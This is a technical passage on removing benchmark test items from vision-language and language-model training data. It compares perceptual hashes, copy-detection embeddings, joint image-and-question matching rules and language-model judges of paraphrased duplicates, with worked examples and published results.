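The team also didn't need MinHash for a rule this strict. A lookup table could find the same matches with 65 lookups per image, one for the hash itself and one for each of the 64 hashes that differ from it by one bit. For larger distances, a developer can cut the hashes into shorter windows and look for pairs that share a whole window. Canva, a graphic design company, searches its images this way, as Willison reports in *19th October 2022* (2022). With eight windows of eight bits, any two hashes that differ in at most seven bits share at least one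 window, because seven changes can affect at most seven of the eight windows.

The Keye team was stricter and removed a whole training sample if any of its images matched a benchmark. This also removes any question and answer that came with the matching image, but it discards more data. If each image has a 0.5% chance of matching, a sample with ten images has about a 5% chance of being removed.

DeepMind, by contrast, did not filter benchmark images out of the web pages used to train *Flamingo* (2022), an early vision-language model, because it thought whole pages with several images were unlikely to contain them. It later checked 185 million images from these pages and found 1,314 potential duplicates of images from the validation and test splits of six benchmarks.

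The Keye team found far more matches in datasets that other researchers had assembled to train vision-language models. The table shows how many training samples matched each benchmark.

| Training dataset | MMBench | MMMU | AI2D | MMStar | MathVista | OCRBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infinity OneVision | 3,459 | 331 | 902 | 3,056 | 2,827 | 826 |
| MMInstruct-QA | 1,349 | 17 | 0 | 265 | 0 | 1 |
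| MMEvol | 1,842 | 140 | 645 | 1,041 | 750 | 380 |

These figures count matching training samples, not leaked test items. MMStar has only 1,500 questions, so the 3,056 matching samples in Infinity OneVision must include many that share a picture, probably because of re-annotation. The search was strict and still found thousands of matches, so it probably missed many edited copies. Some of its matches may be false, though, because AI2D consists of diagrams, MathVista contains many charts, and different diagrams or charts can have the same pHash.

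### Copy-detection models

Neural networks can learn to ignore the edits that defeat hashes. According to *VL-Dedup* (2026), a paper on removing duplicates from image-text data, perceptual hashes find near-identical copies, while copy-detection embeddings also find copies after crops, rotations and colour changes. The embeddings need more computation than the hashes. A Facebook diagram in Hypha's *Similarity at scale* orders methods by increasing computation, from file hashes to perceptual hashes to machine learning.

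General-purpose embeddings such as CLIP's aren't well suited to finding copies. CLIP gives photographs of two different dogs on grass similar embeddings because similar captions fit both, so a search for copies returns false matches. In DataComp's comparison, CLIP missed nearly all the real copies when the threshold was strict enough to avoid most false matches.

Pizzi, Dutta Roy and colleagues (2022), in *A Self-Supervised Descriptor for Image Copy Detection*, developed SSCD, a copy-detection model, at Meta. They count two images as copies only if both come from the same two-dimensional source, so a crop of a photograph of a building is a copy, but a second photograph of the same building isn't.

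SSCD turns each image into 512 numbers. At each training step, the program takes 4,096 images and makes two edited versions of each. The edits include crops, flips, rotations, blurring, colour changes, JPEG compression, and added text and emoji. Some versions blend two images or paste part of one into another to imitate collages. Nobody has to label the data, because the source of each version is already known.

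The network has to pick out each version's partner from all the others. For a version i with partner j, the basic form of the loss, the quantity that training reduces, is

loss = −log [exp(s_ij) / Σ exp(s_ik)]

Here s is the cosine similarity divided by 0.05, and the sum runs over every version k except i. Suppose the partner has a similarity of 0.80 and the only other picture has 0.75. Then s is 16 for the partner and 15 for the other picture, so the fraction is about 0.73 and the loss is about 0.31. If the other picture's similarity falls to 0.50, the fraction rises to about 0.998 and the loss falls nearly to zero. Training therefore lowers the loss by moving copies together and other pictures apart.

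But once the gap is large enough, this loss gives the network little reason to widen it. That is a problem for a search with a single threshold, because unrelated charts might have similarities of around 0.6 while unrelated landscapes have 0.2. Pizzi and colleagues therefore added a second term that spreads the embeddings apart:

spreading loss = −(1/N) Σ log d_i

For each of the N embeddings, d_i is the distance to the nearest embedding that doesn't come from a copy of the same image. A distance of 0.1 adds 2.3 to the sum, 0.5 adds 0.7, and 1 adds nothing. The penalty is steepest for the closest neighbours, so the most crowded embeddings move apart first.

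Adding this term raised SSCD's average precision, which summarises precision and recall over all thresholds, from 33.0 to 50.4 on a benchmark of edited copies. In an earlier experiment, the term made the embeddings less useful for classifying ImageNet photographs. A classifier works best when all photographs of dogs have similar embeddings, but a copy detector has to keep different dogs apart. Giving the term too much weight also harms copy detection, because the embeddings spread out evenly and copies no longer stay near their originals.

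DataComp's search used a different model, from Yokoo's (2021) *Contrastive Learning with Large Memory Bank and Negative Embedding Subtraction*. The model came first among the prize-eligible entries in one track of Facebook's 2021 Image Similarity Challenge (ISC21). Competitors had to identify which of 50,000 images were edited copies of pictures in a set of one million.

Yokoo's training edits are harsher than SSCD's and leave many pictures barely recognisable. They include changing the perspective, shuffling pixels and pasting the picture onto an unrelated background. The program also keeps 20,000 embeddings from earlier steps in memory, so the network learns to tell each picture apart from many more non-copies than a single step provides.

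After training, Yokoo adjusts each embedding to reduce what the picture shares with ordinary look-alikes. The program finds the embedding's ten nearest neighbours in a set that contains no copies, subtracts 0.35 times their average, and rescales the result to length 1. For example, if a picture has the embedding (0.8, 0.6) and all ten neighbours have (1, 0), subtraction gives (0.45, 0.6), which has length 0.75, and rescaling gives (0.6, 0.8). The picture's similarity to those neighbours falls from 0.8 to 0.6, so they would no longer match at a threshold of 0.7.

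The DataComp team found near-duplicates with changed proportions, JPEG compression, overlays, altered colours and even artistic rendering. As a check, it ran ImageNet's training images through the search, which flagged 100% of them as duplicates. This test showed that the system worked on unedited pictures, but it did not measure how well the system finds heavily edited ones.

### Searching billions of embeddings

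DataComp's evaluation sets contain about 700,000 images. Comparing each one with 16.8 billion downloaded images would take about 1.2 × 10^16 comparisons, each involving hundreds of multiplications. A lookup table can't replace these comparisons, because two copies of an image almost never have exactly the same embedding.

Approximate nearest-neighbour search skips most comparisons. One common method groups the test embeddings into clusters, for example 1,000 clusters of 700. For each training image, the program finds the ten clusters with the closest centres and searches only those. This takes 8,000 comparisons (1,000 with the centres and 7,000 with test images) instead of 700,000.

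Programs can also compress the embeddings. At four bytes per number, an embedding of 256 numbers takes 1,024 bytes. A program can cut it into 32 pieces of eight numbers and replace each piece with the closest entry in a list of 256 typical pieces. One byte is enough to identify an entry, so the embedding shrinks to 32 bytes. Similarities computed from compressed embeddings are slightly inaccurate, but the program can recompute those of the most promising matches from the full embeddings.

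Recomputing removes false matches, but it doesn't recover a copy whose original was outside the ten clusters searched. The Flamingo team accepted this risk when it compared its training images with evaluation images. DataComp's developers used a similar search on compressed CLIP embeddings to look for repeated images within their pool, checking each image's 1,000 nearest neighbours.

Developers can also share embeddings of test images. *FineVision* (Wiedmann, Zohar and colleagues, 2025) describes a public training set of 24 million samples for vision-language models. The team also published SSCD embeddings for the test images of 66 benchmarks, so anyone who wants to search another training set for those images only has to embed the training images.

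### Copies that escape and look-alikes that match

Crops defeat perceptual hashes because the program stretches the remaining picture to fill the same small grid, so every wave falls on a different part of the scene. Borders instead squeeze the picture into the middle of the grid. A screenshot of a test chart in a browser window has the same effect on pHash, because the window acts as a thick, irregular border.

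A developer can also hash rotated and mirrored versions of each image. Dalins and colleagues tried this on cropped pictures and found that the closest hashes still differed by about 57 bits on average. Raising the limit from 30 bits to nearly 60 would catch more cropped pictures, but would also produce more false matches and slow down the search.

Copy-detection models handle crops and borders better than perceptual hashes do, but they can miss a copy that fills only a small part of a larger image. If a lecture slide has a test diagram in one corner, the embedding describes the whole slide. Pizzi and colleagues suggest that such cases may need local methods, which compare many small patches of the two images. However, Yokoo's model found a photograph in a small part of another picture, so a single embedding can detect some of these copies.

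False matches are a particular problem for vision-language benchmarks, many of which consist of charts and documents. Two bar charts from the same template may differ only in their labels, so the answer is "2019" for one and "2016" for the other. pHash discards the labels when it shrinks the picture. SSCD learns to ignore added text because that helps it recognise a photograph with a caption across it, but this also makes it unreliable for charts. Pizzi and colleagues acknowledge that the model isn't precise on images made up entirely of text. They found that it was somewhat insensitive to text even when they trained it without adding text to the images.

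Shrunk to 32 × 32 pixels, a scanned page of print becomes a grey block with white margins, and thousands of pages share that layout. Product photographs on white backgrounds also look alike at this size. Medical scans cause false matches too, as the SLAKE comparison showed. PDQ's quality score can flag a picture with too little detail, but pHash has no such score.

Metzger's low removal rates don't show that copy-detection models can tell charts apart. Most of the figures were graphs and plots, but the evaluation sets had a very different mix of subjects, including aircraft, traffic signs and house numbers, so there were few test charts for a chart to match, correctly or incorrectly.

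A second photograph of the same scene is harder to classify. Pizzi and colleagues report that SSCD sometimes identifies different photographs of a landmark as copies, which is a mistake under their definition. Whether it is a mistake for decontamination depends on the test question. A labelled photograph of a cathedral can help a model answer "What is this building?" about another photograph, but it won't help with "How many people are on the steps?"

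False matches may also explain part of DataComp's large total. DataComp flagged 470 million images, about 670 for every evaluation image. Websites copy popular pictures many times, but an average this high suggests that many of the flagged images were only look-alikes. Someone training on billions of web images may not mind losing them, but a developer who wants a model to read charts could lose the most useful training examples by removing every chart that resembles a test chart.

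Checking matches by eye solves this problem on a small scale but is impractical for 470 million images. Vemulapalli, Pouransari and colleagues (2023), in *Knowledge Transfer from Vision Foundation Models for Efficient Training*, marked an image as a possible leak if its embedding was very similar to one from the target dataset. They then inspected each marked image next to its five nearest neighbours in that dataset and removed only the confirmed leaks.

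Wiedmann and colleagues decided that a match was not definitive evidence of a leak and released FineVision without removing the flagged images. The Keye team relied on images alone to filter its pretraining data, but in later training stages it removed a sample only if both the image and the question resembled those of a test item.

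## Requiring the image and the question to match together

As a general rule, *20/20 Vision Language Models* counts a training document as a leak only if its image and text both closely match a test item. The DatologyAI team trained small vision-language models on about ten million single-image examples from MAmmoTH-VL, a public collection.

The strongest argument for requiring both matches is that either one alone can be misleading. A test item may ask about the colour of a bus in a street scene, while re-annotated training data pairs the same image with a question about a shop sign. Removing that training example would discard useful data. Matching on the question alone would cause the same problem, since "What is the title of this chart?" accompanies thousands of unrelated charts.

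Requiring both the image and the question to match sharply reduces false alarms. Suppose an image test wrongly flags 2% of harmless documents and a text test wrongly flags 1%. If the errors are independent, both tests flag only 0.02% of harmless documents, or 2,000 in ten million, while at least one test flags about 298,000. But requiring both matches also misses more real leaks. If the image test finds 90% of leaks and the text test independently finds 80%, both find 72%, while at least one finds 98%. The assumption of independent errors is also optimistic for charts, because charts made from the same template tend to come with the same questions, so both tests can wrongly flag the same document.

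*M3OPD-Reasoner* (2026), a recipe for training models to reason about images and video, applies separate, strict rules to text and images. Its text search ignores questions shorter than 50 characters, such as the one about the chart's title. It treats a 13-gram as a template if more than 20 training examples share it. A text match then requires half of a test item's 13-grams when templates are excluded, or 90% when they are included. An image match requires pHashes that differ in at most 4 of 64 bits, and a 256-bit hash must confirm it. All the rules together, including some for video, removed 203 examples from fine-tuning sets of 1.35 million and 1,024 from reinforcement learning sets of about 193,000. Separate rules can therefore remove little data, but these leave short questions without any text check and still discard examples that pair an old photograph with a new question.

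### Image first, then text

The DatologyAI team computes image embeddings with DINOv2, a general-purpose network that Meta trained without labels. For each training document, the program finds the highest cosine similarity between any of the document's images and any test image. It doesn't average the similarities because an average would hide one test chart among nine unrelated photographs. If the highest similarity is below 0.95, the document stays in the training data.

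A cosine similarity of 0.95 is a loose threshold for DINOv2, which is not a copy-detection model. Two embeddings can point 18 degrees apart and still reach it. The image stage therefore lets many look-alikes through, and the text stage has to separate them from real copies.

The text stage joins each test item's question and answer, removes image tags and speaker labels, converts everything to lower case and evens out the spacing. It then lists the item's 4-grams, or its 3-grams if the joined text has fewer than ten words. Containment is the share of these n-grams that also occur in the training document:

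C = |N(test) ∩ N(training)| / |N(test)|

Here N is the set of different n-grams in a text. The program removes the document if C is at least 0.8 for any test item.

The algorithm is looser than the team's definition of a leak, which requires image and text to match the same test item. Once a document's image resembles any test image, the program compares the document's text with every test item, including those with different pictures. The team did this because test items can share a picture. In AI2D, for example, one science diagram may come with several questions, and the closest image match may lead to the wrong one. But the program can also remove a document whose image resembles test chart A and whose text matches a question about test chart B. Comparing the text with every item whose image similarity to the document's image reaches 0.95, and no others, would solve the AI2D problem without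 this side effect.

### Why containment runs one way and includes the answer

Training documents often surround a question and answer with pages of explanation. Suppose an 11-word test item, which has eight 4-grams, appears in full in a 200-word document, which has 197. All eight of the item's 4-grams occur in the document, so containment is 1. In the other direction, only 8 of the document's 197, or 4%, occur in the test item. The same dilution makes MinHash miss such copies.

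*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) reaches the same conclusion for text alone. The developers of the language model Beam remove a document if it contains at least 30% of an evaluation item's 13-grams, a limit they chose after testing precision and recall. This limit isn't necessarily stricter or more lenient than 80% of 4-grams. Changing three widely spaced words in a 60-word item leaves 9 of its 48 13-grams intact (19%), but 45 of its 57 4-grams (79%).

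The DatologyAI team includes the answer because questions alone are too generic. N-grams that run from the end of the question into the answer belong to one particular item. The effect shows in a test item with the question "What was the revenue of the firm in 2019" and the answer "14.2 million". Joined together, they have eleven words and these eight 4-grams:

1. what was the revenue
2. was the revenue of
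3. the revenue of the
4. revenue of the firm
5. of the firm in
6. the firm in 2019
7. firm in 2019 14.2
8. in 2019 14.2 million

The table compares the item with five training texts.

| Training text | Shared 4-grams | Containment |
|---|---|---|
| Same question, same answer | 8 | 1 |
| Same question, then a sentence of working, then "14.2 million" | 6 | 0.75 |
| Same question about another firm's chart, "8.6 million" | 6 | 0.75 |
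| "How much revenue did the firm have in 2019", "14.2 million" | 1 | 0.125 |
| "What was the profit of the firm in 2018", "3.1 million" | 1 | 0.125 |

The question about another firm's chart would score 1 without the answer, but including the answer lowers its score to 0.75, below the threshold. Including the answer can also hide a real leak. If a sentence of working separates the question from the answer, the two n-grams that join them disappear, and the copy also scores 0.75 and is missed. Such explanations are common in MAmmoTH-VL, where models rewrote many answers as step-by-step reasoning. A longer question would still match, because two missing n-grams would lower its score less.

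A threshold of 0.7 would catch the copy that includes the working. It would also flag the text about the other firm, but the image stage can clear that text if the two charts look different.

No word threshold can separate the last two texts, because each shares only four words with the test item. The paraphrase shares "in 2019 14.2 million", and the new question shares "of the firm in". If both accompany the test chart, the image stage can't separate them either, so any threshold that keeps the legitimate new question also keeps the leaked paraphrase.

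Short questions can cause the opposite error. "Which year had the highest sales" with the answer "2019" has seven words, which the program splits into five 3-grams. The same question with the answer "2016" shares four of them, so the overlap reaches exactly 0.8. If the two charts come from the same template, the similarity of their embeddings may well exceed 0.95, and the program would remove a training example with a different chart and a different answer. *K2-Horizon* (2026), on a family of open language models, reports increasing the length of the n-grams for questions from five tokens to eight, which reduces chance matches by requiring a longer shared passage.

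### Adjusting the thresholds for each benchmark

The DatologyAI team uses 0.95 and 0.8 as defaults and adjusts them for some benchmarks. The team tried text thresholds from 0.4 to 1 and had a language model judge a sample of the flagged pairs. This estimates precision at each threshold but can't estimate recall, because the sample contains no leaks that the program failed to flag.

Some benchmarks needed a lower text threshold, which the team attributes to "fact-dump contamination" and "instruction-template walls". The first presumably means training text that lists facts about a picture, including the answer, without asking the test question. The second presumably means standard instructions that make up much of a test item's text. For example, if the revenue question ends with "Answer using a single word or phrase", the item grows to 18 words and fifteen 4-grams. A training document with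 the same question and answer but no instruction shares only six of those 4-grams, so containment is 0.4.

For other benchmarks, the text doesn't help identify duplicates. A RefCOCO phrase such as "man on the left" fits countless photographs, and the answer is a position in the picture. For RefCOCO, the PixMo benchmark and most tests of scenes and spatial relations, the program removes a document based on the image alone, at a similarity of at least 0.995. This higher threshold limits the angle between two embeddings to less than 6 degrees, which compensates for the missing text check but makes the program more likely to miss an edited copy. Matching on the image alone also departs from the team's principle, since the program removes a RefCOCO test image even if it comes with an unrelated question.

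### What the rule removed

The DatologyAI team searched for items from 62 evaluations and removed 0.19% of the training corpus. Matches with VQA v2, a set of questions about COCO photographs, made up 0.071% of the corpus. MathVista, a benchmark of math problems with pictures, accounted for 0.064%, and OCR-VQA, which asks about text on book covers, for 0.025%. No other benchmark exceeded 0.011%. The removals were concentrated among matches with benchmarks that share image sources with common training datasets.

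Several training documents can match one test item, as in the Keye team's counts. If the team used the usual test version of MathVista, which has 1,000 questions, 0.064% of ten million documents is about six per question. Repetition could explain this, because MAmmoTH-VL combines many datasets that overlap heavily.

Each version of RefCOCO matched less than 0.01% of the corpus, or fewer than 1,000 documents in ten million. That is surprising, because Lu and colleagues found that all of RefCOCO's test images also appear in the COCO caption data, which developers reuse constantly. Perhaps MAmmoTH-VL contains few of these photographs, or perhaps the threshold of 0.995 missed resized copies. Which explanation is right matters because RefCOCO showed one of the team's largest gains, from 44.3% to 85.1% for a model with about two billion parameters, although the baseline model also trained on filtered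 data.

A filtered corpus is clean only for the benchmarks its developers chose. *K2-Horizon* reports that its developers scanned for 208 benchmarks but removed matches for only the 18 on which they published results. Anyone who reuses such a corpus with another benchmark has to search it again.

### One chart question and five training documents

The revenue question can also show how the joint rule compares with the other methods. The test item consists of a bar chart, the question about 2019 and the answer "14.2 million". The five training documents are:

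- **A:** the same image file with the same question and answer.
- **B:** the same chart saved again as a lower-quality JPEG, with the same question and answer.
- **C:** the same image file with the question about profit in 2018.
- **D:** a chart of another firm in a different design, with the same question and the answer "8.6 million".
- **E:** the original figures redrawn as a line chart, with the paraphrased question and the answer "14.2 million".

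The results in the table are as expected, given how each method works. The word match uses the joined question and answer with a threshold of 0.8. To compare meaning, a model takes both images and both texts as input and outputs whether the two items pose the same problem.

| Document | File hash | Perceptual hash | Image embedding | Word match | Judgement of meaning | Joint rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
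| A: same file and question | Match | Match | Match | Match | Match | Remove |
| B: recompressed file | No | Match | Match | Match | Match | Remove |
| C: same chart, new question | Match | Match | Match | No | No | Keep |
| D: different chart, same question | No | No | Probably not | No | No | Keep |
| E: redrawn chart, paraphrase | No | No | Probably not | No | Match | Keep |

The judge needs to see the images. D looks like a leak if the judge sees only the questions, because its wording is identical to the test item's. Adding the answers makes D look harmless and E look like a leak, but "the firm" in E could still be any firm that earned 14.2 million. Only the charts show that E uses the test item's figures.

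The methods treat C differently because developers disagree about whether it should be removed. A developer who objects to any training on test images would remove A, B and C, and one who objects to training on the same problem would remove A, B and E. The joint rule removes only A and B.

### Cheap methods first

Developers usually run these methods in order of how much computation they need, starting with hashes and word matches, which need little. Embedding images requires running a neural network on each one, and comparing meaning requires running a much larger model on every pair.

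Judging every pair is expensive because there are so many. Ten million training documents and 50,000 test items form 5 × 10^11 pairs. At an assumed price of a hundredth of a cent per judgement, judging them all would cost $50 million. Judging only 100,000 pairs that cheaper methods had already selected would cost $10.

*MoLE* (2026), which introduces a method for visual reasoning, describes a search in this order. The developers drew 63,000 training examples from a collection of 889,489 records and checked each record as they drew it, so they never had to search the whole collection. If a record failed, they drew another. The check had four steps:

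1. Compare hashes of the file and of its pixels with those of the test images. Any match discards the record.
2. Select test images that might match. The program uses pHash, dHash and DINOv2 embeddings of the full image and five crops, taking the 20 nearest test images for each view. If the question is identical to a test question, it takes the nearest 100.
3. Shrink both images to 256 × 256 pixels and compare their proportions, colours and patterns of light and dark.
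4. If they still don't match, look for corresponding details, such as corners and edges, and test whether one picture fits over part of the other. This can catch crops.

The thresholds depend on what happens after a match. *MoLE* allows two pHashes to differ in up to 12 bits because a match only leads to closer inspection. *M3OPD-Reasoner* allows a difference of only 4 bits because it removes the example once a longer hash confirms the match. *Dataset Collections* (2026), which covers duplicates in public sets of 3D medical scans, likewise recommends treating perceptual-hash matches as candidate evidence of overlap, not as proof.

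*MoLE* uses identical questions only to find more candidates, then discards candidates based on the images alone. It would therefore discard A, B and C from the example, as would the Keye team's rule for pretraining data.

The joint rule removes a document only if both tests succeed, so the tests can run in either order without changing which documents are removed. If the text test ran first, the program would need to embed only the images whose text had matched. The DatologyAI team needs embeddings for all the images anyway, because its rule for RefCOCO and similar benchmarks has no text test.

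Xin (2026), in *What Should We Remove?*, tested a sequence like this on text by comparing rules for removing leaked problems from 16 mathematics training sets. Two people labelled pairs of training and test problems without knowing which rules had flagged them. The table shows the results for 146 pairs from datasets and test questions that Xin had set aside, and the number of items removed from the full 1.67 million training items.

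| Rule | Precision | Recall | Items removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 100% | 7% | 82 |
| Exact or word match | 70% | 30% | 1,021 |
| Exact or word match, or text embeddings with a similarity of at least 0.90 | 67% | 88% | 2,720 |
| Exact match, or a language model's judgement of selected pairs | 98% | 98% | 1,314 |

The last rule also uses fixed similarity limits for pairs that the language model hasn't judged. It found more leaks than the embedding rule while removing fewer than half as many items. However, the recall figures cover only leaks that were selected as candidates by at least one of the methods that use less compute. If none of those methods selects a paraphrase, it never reaches the language model and doesn't count as a miss. The sample also contains no images, and Xin counted a problem with changed numbers as a different problem.

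### Objections to the joint rule

Document E shows the rule's main weakness, and a paraphrased question next to the original chart would be missed just as easily. The DatologyAI team replies that it prefers false alarms to missed leaks, and its comparison of each text with every test item reflects that preference. But the program removes a document only if both the image and the question match, which favours keeping documents. A better remedy would be to have a language model judge the text, instead of using the word count, once the images match. The model would have to compare each document only with the test items that share its image.

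Another objection is that the language model's earlier training text, which the team can't filter, may have included test questions. The team replies that its curated and baseline models start from the same Qwen3 language models, so the risk is the same for both. This is a good defence of the difference between their scores, but the scores themselves could still be inflated.

A partial remedy is to drop questions that models can answer without the picture, as the team does in its own evaluation suite, *DatBench* (2026). *MIRAGE* (2026) proposes running every model being compared without images and removing each question that any of them answers correctly. This is very strict for multiple-choice tests, because if five models guess independently among four options, at least one is right 76% of the time. *Hierarchical Compression of Vision-Language Model Benchmarks* (2026) instead removes an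 item if the models' average score without images is at least two thirds. Together with a filter for items that every model gets right, this removed 30% of 386,324 items from 43 benchmarks. Neither method distinguishes a leaked answer from an easy guess, such as the colour of a banana.

The last objection is that training on a test image may help a model even when the image is paired with a different question. The team regards such examples as legitimate training data, but whether they raise scores would have to be tested. The team's argument also assumes that an image can be paired with more than one question. In RVL-CDIP, a collection of scanned documents, the task is always to name the type of document, so a training label for a test image gives away the answer. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026) goes further and counts two forms as near-duplicates if they share a template but have different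 entries. That makes sense for recognising invoices, but not for asking how much a customer owes, because that answer depends on the entries.

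## Test items repeated in other words

Every filter except a judgement of meaning missed Document E, the redrawn chart with a paraphrased question. Some researchers would still call it a leak, because they consider a training document a semantic duplicate of a test item if learning to solve the problem in the document is enough to solve the test item, even if the wording and picture differ.

### Rephrased questions and a two-step filter

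Yang, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples*, measured how much paraphrased test questions in training data can raise benchmark scores. They had a language model reword test questions, and reword them again if a detector such as an n-gram search still matched them to the originals. They then fine-tuned other models on the reworded questions and scored them on the original tests.

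After training on reworded test items, a Llama 2 model with 13 billion parameters rose from 54.8% to 89.9% on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, and from 28.7% to 95.3% on GSM-8K, a set of arithmetic word problems. A related model rose from 36.0% to 81.1% on HumanEval, a set of short Python tasks. These gains are far larger than an accidental leak would produce, because the researchers trained the models on little besides these items, repeated sixteen times for MMLU. But the experiment shows that removing exact copies of test items from training data isn't enough.

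Yang and colleagues also proposed a two-step filter. For each test item, an embedding search finds the k most similar training examples. A strong language model then judges whether each one is a rewording of the test item. Nvidia's recent filter and the best rule in Xin's comparison use the same approach.

To compare methods, Yang and colleagues built sets of 200 question pairs from three MMLU subjects. Half the pairs were real matches and half were random. The table gives the lowest and highest F1 scores across the subjects. F1 combines precision P and recall R as 2PR / (P + R). A perfect score is 1, and random guessing here scores 0.5.

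| Method | Unchanged questions | Reworded in English | Translated into Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10-grams | 0.82–1 | 0 | 0 |
| Standard embeddings | 0.98–1 | 0.81–0.99 | 0–0.18 |
| Multilingual embeddings | 0.94–1 | 0.11–0.99 | 0.94–1 |
| Language-model judge | 1 | 0.94–0.97 | 0.95–0.99 |

The judge made no false matches, so its F1 scores imply that it found between 89% and 98% of the reworded and translated questions. Embeddings alone are less reliable because no threshold suits every subject. Questions about abstract algebra all resemble one another, so a threshold of 0.4 produces many false matches there, while a threshold of 0.8 misses paraphrases in sociology. However, the non-matching pairs in the judge's test were random, which made them easier to reject than the pairs from a real search, which are the most confusing ones available.

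The filter found duplicates in datasets that developers were already using. It flagged rewordings of 21 of HumanEval's 164 problems (12.8%) in CodeAlpaca, a set of 20,000 programming examples written by an OpenAI model. It also flagged 79 of the 5,000 test problems in MATH, a mathematics benchmark, as rewordings of problems in the benchmark's training split. One test question is "How many three-digit positive integers are multiples of 11?" and the matching training question is "How many positive 3-digit numbers are divisible by 11?"

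Such pairs can arise without anyone copying the test. Spiesberger and colleagues note in *soft contamination*, an earlier draft of their paper, that people can independently invent the same exercise.

### Searching Olmo 3's training data

Spiesberger and colleagues searched a much larger body of text, using the definition at the start of this section. The definition works in only one direction, so a training problem about sorting a list of any length covers a test item about sorting five numbers, but not the reverse. Their instructions to the judge were looser than the definition, since a training example also counted if it supplied the main insight needed for the test problem.

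They embedded all of Olmo 3's post-training data and a random 1% of its pretraining data. For each test problem and each of five datasets, they took the 0.1% of texts with the highest cosine similarity to the problem and had Google's Gemini 3 Flash judge 100 of them. Gemini 3 Pro, a stronger model, rechecked the pairs that Flash had flagged.

The results differed widely between benchmarks:

- **MBPP**, a set of beginners' Python exercises: every problem had at least one semantic duplicate.
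- **CodeForces**: 76% of the problems had one. Checking only the single closest text for each problem, as Yang and colleagues did in some searches, would have given 28%.
- **ZebraLogic**: the search found many exact copies, as described earlier, but few semantic duplicates.
- **MuSR**, a set of long stories with a puzzle to solve: the search found none. The closest texts had a similarity of only about 0.4.

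The researchers labelled 190 pairs by hand to check the first judge. It recognised at least 96% of the pairs that posed the same task. The judge missed 30.4% of the CodeForces pairs and 16.5% of the MBPP pairs in which the test problem was a special case of the training problem. It wrongly flagged at most 5.5% of the pairs that weren't duplicates.

Spiesberger and colleagues describe their prevalence figures as lower bounds because they searched little of the pretraining data and the judge missed some duplicates. But false matches raise the figures, and even a low rate of them can greatly inflate a count of problems with at least one match. If a judge wrongly flags 4.5% of unrelated pairs, as the first judge did for MBPP, a problem with no duplicates has a 99% chance of at least one false match among 100 candidates (1 − 0.955^100).

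About 40% of the MBPP candidates were duplicates, far more than errors could explain, and the exercises are so basic that any large collection of code will contain them. The CodeForces result is less certain. With 468 problems, five datasets and 100 candidates from each, the judge evaluated about 234,000 pairs. About 1 in 200 of these (1,150) passed both checks, so a combined false-match rate of a quarter of a percent would account for half of them. The hand-labelled sample contained only 23 unrelated CodeForces pairs, too few to rule out such a rate.

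GPT-4's search for 50-character strings removed 6.5% of the confirmed pairs for CodeForces and 0.3% for MBPP, the most of any published decontamination procedure. Anthropic's procedure for Claude Opus 4.5 removed 0.8% and 0.04%. All the methods together removed 10.9% and 0.6%. The comparison is somewhat unfair to word matching, because the Olmo team had already filtered the data with it and probably removed many of the copies it can find.

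Spiesberger and colleagues suggest that someone release a small, open model that recognises semantic duplicates, and they trained two as a first step. Measured against the judge's labels, the one for CodeForces found 84% of the duplicates in a validation set with 97% precision. But a quarter of the pairs in that set were duplicates. If only one candidate in 100 were a duplicate, the same error rates would give a precision of about 52%, so a developer would discard nearly one harmless text for every real duplicate removed.

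### Seven forms of duplicate

A language model sorted the 1,150 CodeForces pairs and a sample of 1,200 MBPP pairs into seven forms.

| Relation of the training text to the test problem | CodeForces | MBPP |
|---|---|---|
| Almost the same words | 15.3% | 2.2% |
| Paraphrase in the same language | 9.9% | 19.3% |
| Same task in another programming language | 0.3% | 7.9% |
| Same task in another natural language | 1.6% | 1.0% |
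| Opposite task, solved by the same logic | 1.6% | 4.1% |
| More general task | 8.0% | 22.6% |
| Different task, solved by the same algorithm | 63.2% | 42.9% |

Only the first four forms pose the same problem. They make up 27% of the CodeForces pairs and 30% of the MBPP pairs, so most of the duplicates count only under the broader definition.

One MBPP pair shows how broadly that definition can be applied. The test item asks for the largest difference between the number of 0s and the number of 1s in any stretch of a binary string. The training example asks for the largest sum of consecutive numbers in a list. Replacing each 0 with 1 and each 1 with −1 turns the first problem into the second. For example, the string 0010011 becomes 1, 1, −1, 1, 1, −1, −1, and the first five numbers give the largest sum, 3. Learning to solve the list problem is not quite enough to solve the string problem,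 because a programmer still has to think of this substitution.

Some duplicates could teach a wrong answer. One confirmed match for an exercise on the volume of a sphere is a C function that computes 4/3 by whole-number division, which gives 1, so every volume comes out a quarter too small. The judge accepted the pair because its instructions were to compare the tasks and ignore the solutions.

### What happens when a model trains on duplicates

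To measure the effect on scores, Spiesberger and colleagues split each of three benchmarks in half. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter version of Olmo 3 on duplicates of one half (the seen items) and tested it on the original items from both halves. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote worked solutions for the model to learn from.

The researchers created the duplicates differently for each benchmark. MuSR's murder mysteries come from logic trees, which set out each suspect's means, motive and opportunity. They wrote new stories from the same trees or changed branches that didn't affect the answer. For ZebraLogic, they paraphrased the puzzles, shuffled the clues or replaced categories such as colours with shapes. For MBPP, they paraphrased the exercises and wrote alternative solutions. As a comparison, they also fine-tuned the model on the texts in Olmo 3's own data that were most similar to the test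 items but weren't duplicates.

The table gives accuracy on seen and unseen items, with a range where the researchers tried several versions.

| Benchmark | Before | Exact copies: seen / unseen | Semantic duplicates: seen / unseen | Similar texts, not duplicates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR | 66.0% | 87.9% / 87.3% | 85.7–87.5% / 86.0–87.9% | 65.3–68.6% |
| ZebraLogic | 36.9% | 48.4% / 43.4% | 28.0–39.2% / 28.4–36.8% | 22.9% |
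| MBPP | 46.4% | 63.0% / 48.8% | 55.1% / 53.6% | 48.8% |

On MuSR, every kind of duplicate raised accuracy by about 20 points on both seen and unseen items. On ZebraLogic, semantic duplicates had little or no effect, and combining all three changes lowered accuracy by almost 9 points. Olmo 3 had already trained on about half of ZebraLogic's test items, so many of the "unseen" ones weren't new to it. On MBPP, semantic duplicates appear to raise accuracy on unseen items more than exact copies do, but each of these scores has a standard error of about 3.4 points.

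Accuracy also depends on which model writes the worked solutions. When Claude wrote them for MuSR, accuracy reached 86–87%, but in a matching run with GPT-4.1 mini, a weaker model, it reached only 81–83%. Part of the gain therefore comes from imitating a better solver.

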